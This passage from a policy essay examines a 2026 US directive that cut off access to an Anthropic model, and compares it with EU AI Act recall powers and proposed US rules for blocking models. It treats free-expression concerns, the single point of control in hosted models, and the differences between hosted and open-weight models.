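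The secrecy also made it hard to rule out other motives. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a security risk after a dispute about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. The government could have at least partly addressed this speculation by publishing its reasons for the directive. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against it, although OpenAI was treated much more gently.

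### State control of a means of expression

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing who could use new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her criticism would apply even if every choice had been correct, because a rejected company had no published standard to meet and no obvious place to appeal.

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a civil-liberties group that campaigns for free speech, also warned that a few people would control "an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). People use language models to write, translate and look things up. The directive was about hacking, but it also stopped people from using Fable to draft a speech or study a government's record.

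The harm to expression in June was limited, because users could turn to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. There is no sign that Commerce objected to Fable's output. Coleman worries that a later administration could use the same power against a model whose answers it dislikes. Because a government can cut off every provider it regulates, users might not be able to switch to a competitor, as they can when one company rejects them.

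When asked whether the restrictions undermined American efforts to build an alliance around AI, the State Department replied that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in them. This answers an objection about trade and alliances, but not Coleman's objection about accountability.

### One place to switch a model off

Commerce could cut off access to Fable worldwide by writing to one company, because every request, whether through the app, the API or another firm's cloud service, depended on Anthropic's permission to run the model. Hosting let Anthropic withdraw a model, and anyone with legal power over Anthropic could make it do so.

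The government could not cut off access to Kimi K2.7, because people had already downloaded the weights. The directive therefore removed a model with classifiers, monitoring and 30 days of records, while an open model that could do the disputed task stayed available without any of these.

A quick way to withdraw a model is valuable when the danger is real. If Fable had been helping people attack hospitals, losing it for 18 days would have been worth it. But a government can withdraw a model just as quickly when the evidence is poor, and the people who lose access may have no vote in that country. A German company that had built a product on Fable lost access to the model because of an American decision about American export law. The company now has a reason to keep an open model as a backup, even a worse one that nobody monitors.

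### The review process by December

The administration met its 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking skills, because attackers could learn from them. The need to keep companies' deadlines and rights of appeal secret is less clear.

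On 29 September the government added a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of commitments to internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. The accord mostly concerns how companies supervise their models rather than who may use them.

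Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January.

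Six months after the order, the United States had a secret review framework and a public accord, both voluntary. Neither removed the export powers that Commerce had claimed in June, so a company that followed both could still receive another letter.

### Rules for blocking a model

The European Union's power to restrict models is set out in published law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, and under Article 93 it can tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

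These powers apply to the European market rather than to people of a certain nationality. A provider could comply by blocking access from EU countries, which is much easier than checking passports. Companies know their duties in advance and can challenge a fine in court. The process would probably take longer than 90 minutes, which is a disadvantage in an emergency. A recall would not affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

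American lawmakers were considering something similar. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft by Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

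This would have prevented the June directive in the form it took. Commerce would have had to show a judge what the bypass could do, and from what is publicly known of the case, the government would have struggled to meet the threshold. Requiring the government to go before a judge is clearly better than letting it act by private letter. The threshold is more debatable, because Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high one, and evidence that a model could cause a disaster may be uncertain until somebody tries to cause one.

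Amodei's essay of 30 November called for broader powers. He proposed that government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and that regulators be able to block training as well as release if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the proposal would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied, and would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Letting states do so is in tension with the draft bill, which would override some state laws.

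*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Trump has argued that strict rules would help China catch up. Other critics think the proposal is too weak, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

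Any of these blocking powers would have to be used on open weights before publication. Testing before release therefore matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, which a regulator can still stop later. The powers also would not reach developers in countries that don't cooperate. In response, Amodei proposes blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending Chinese access to data centres abroad and cracking down on distillation. These measures could delay Chinese open models but would not affect those already on people's computers.
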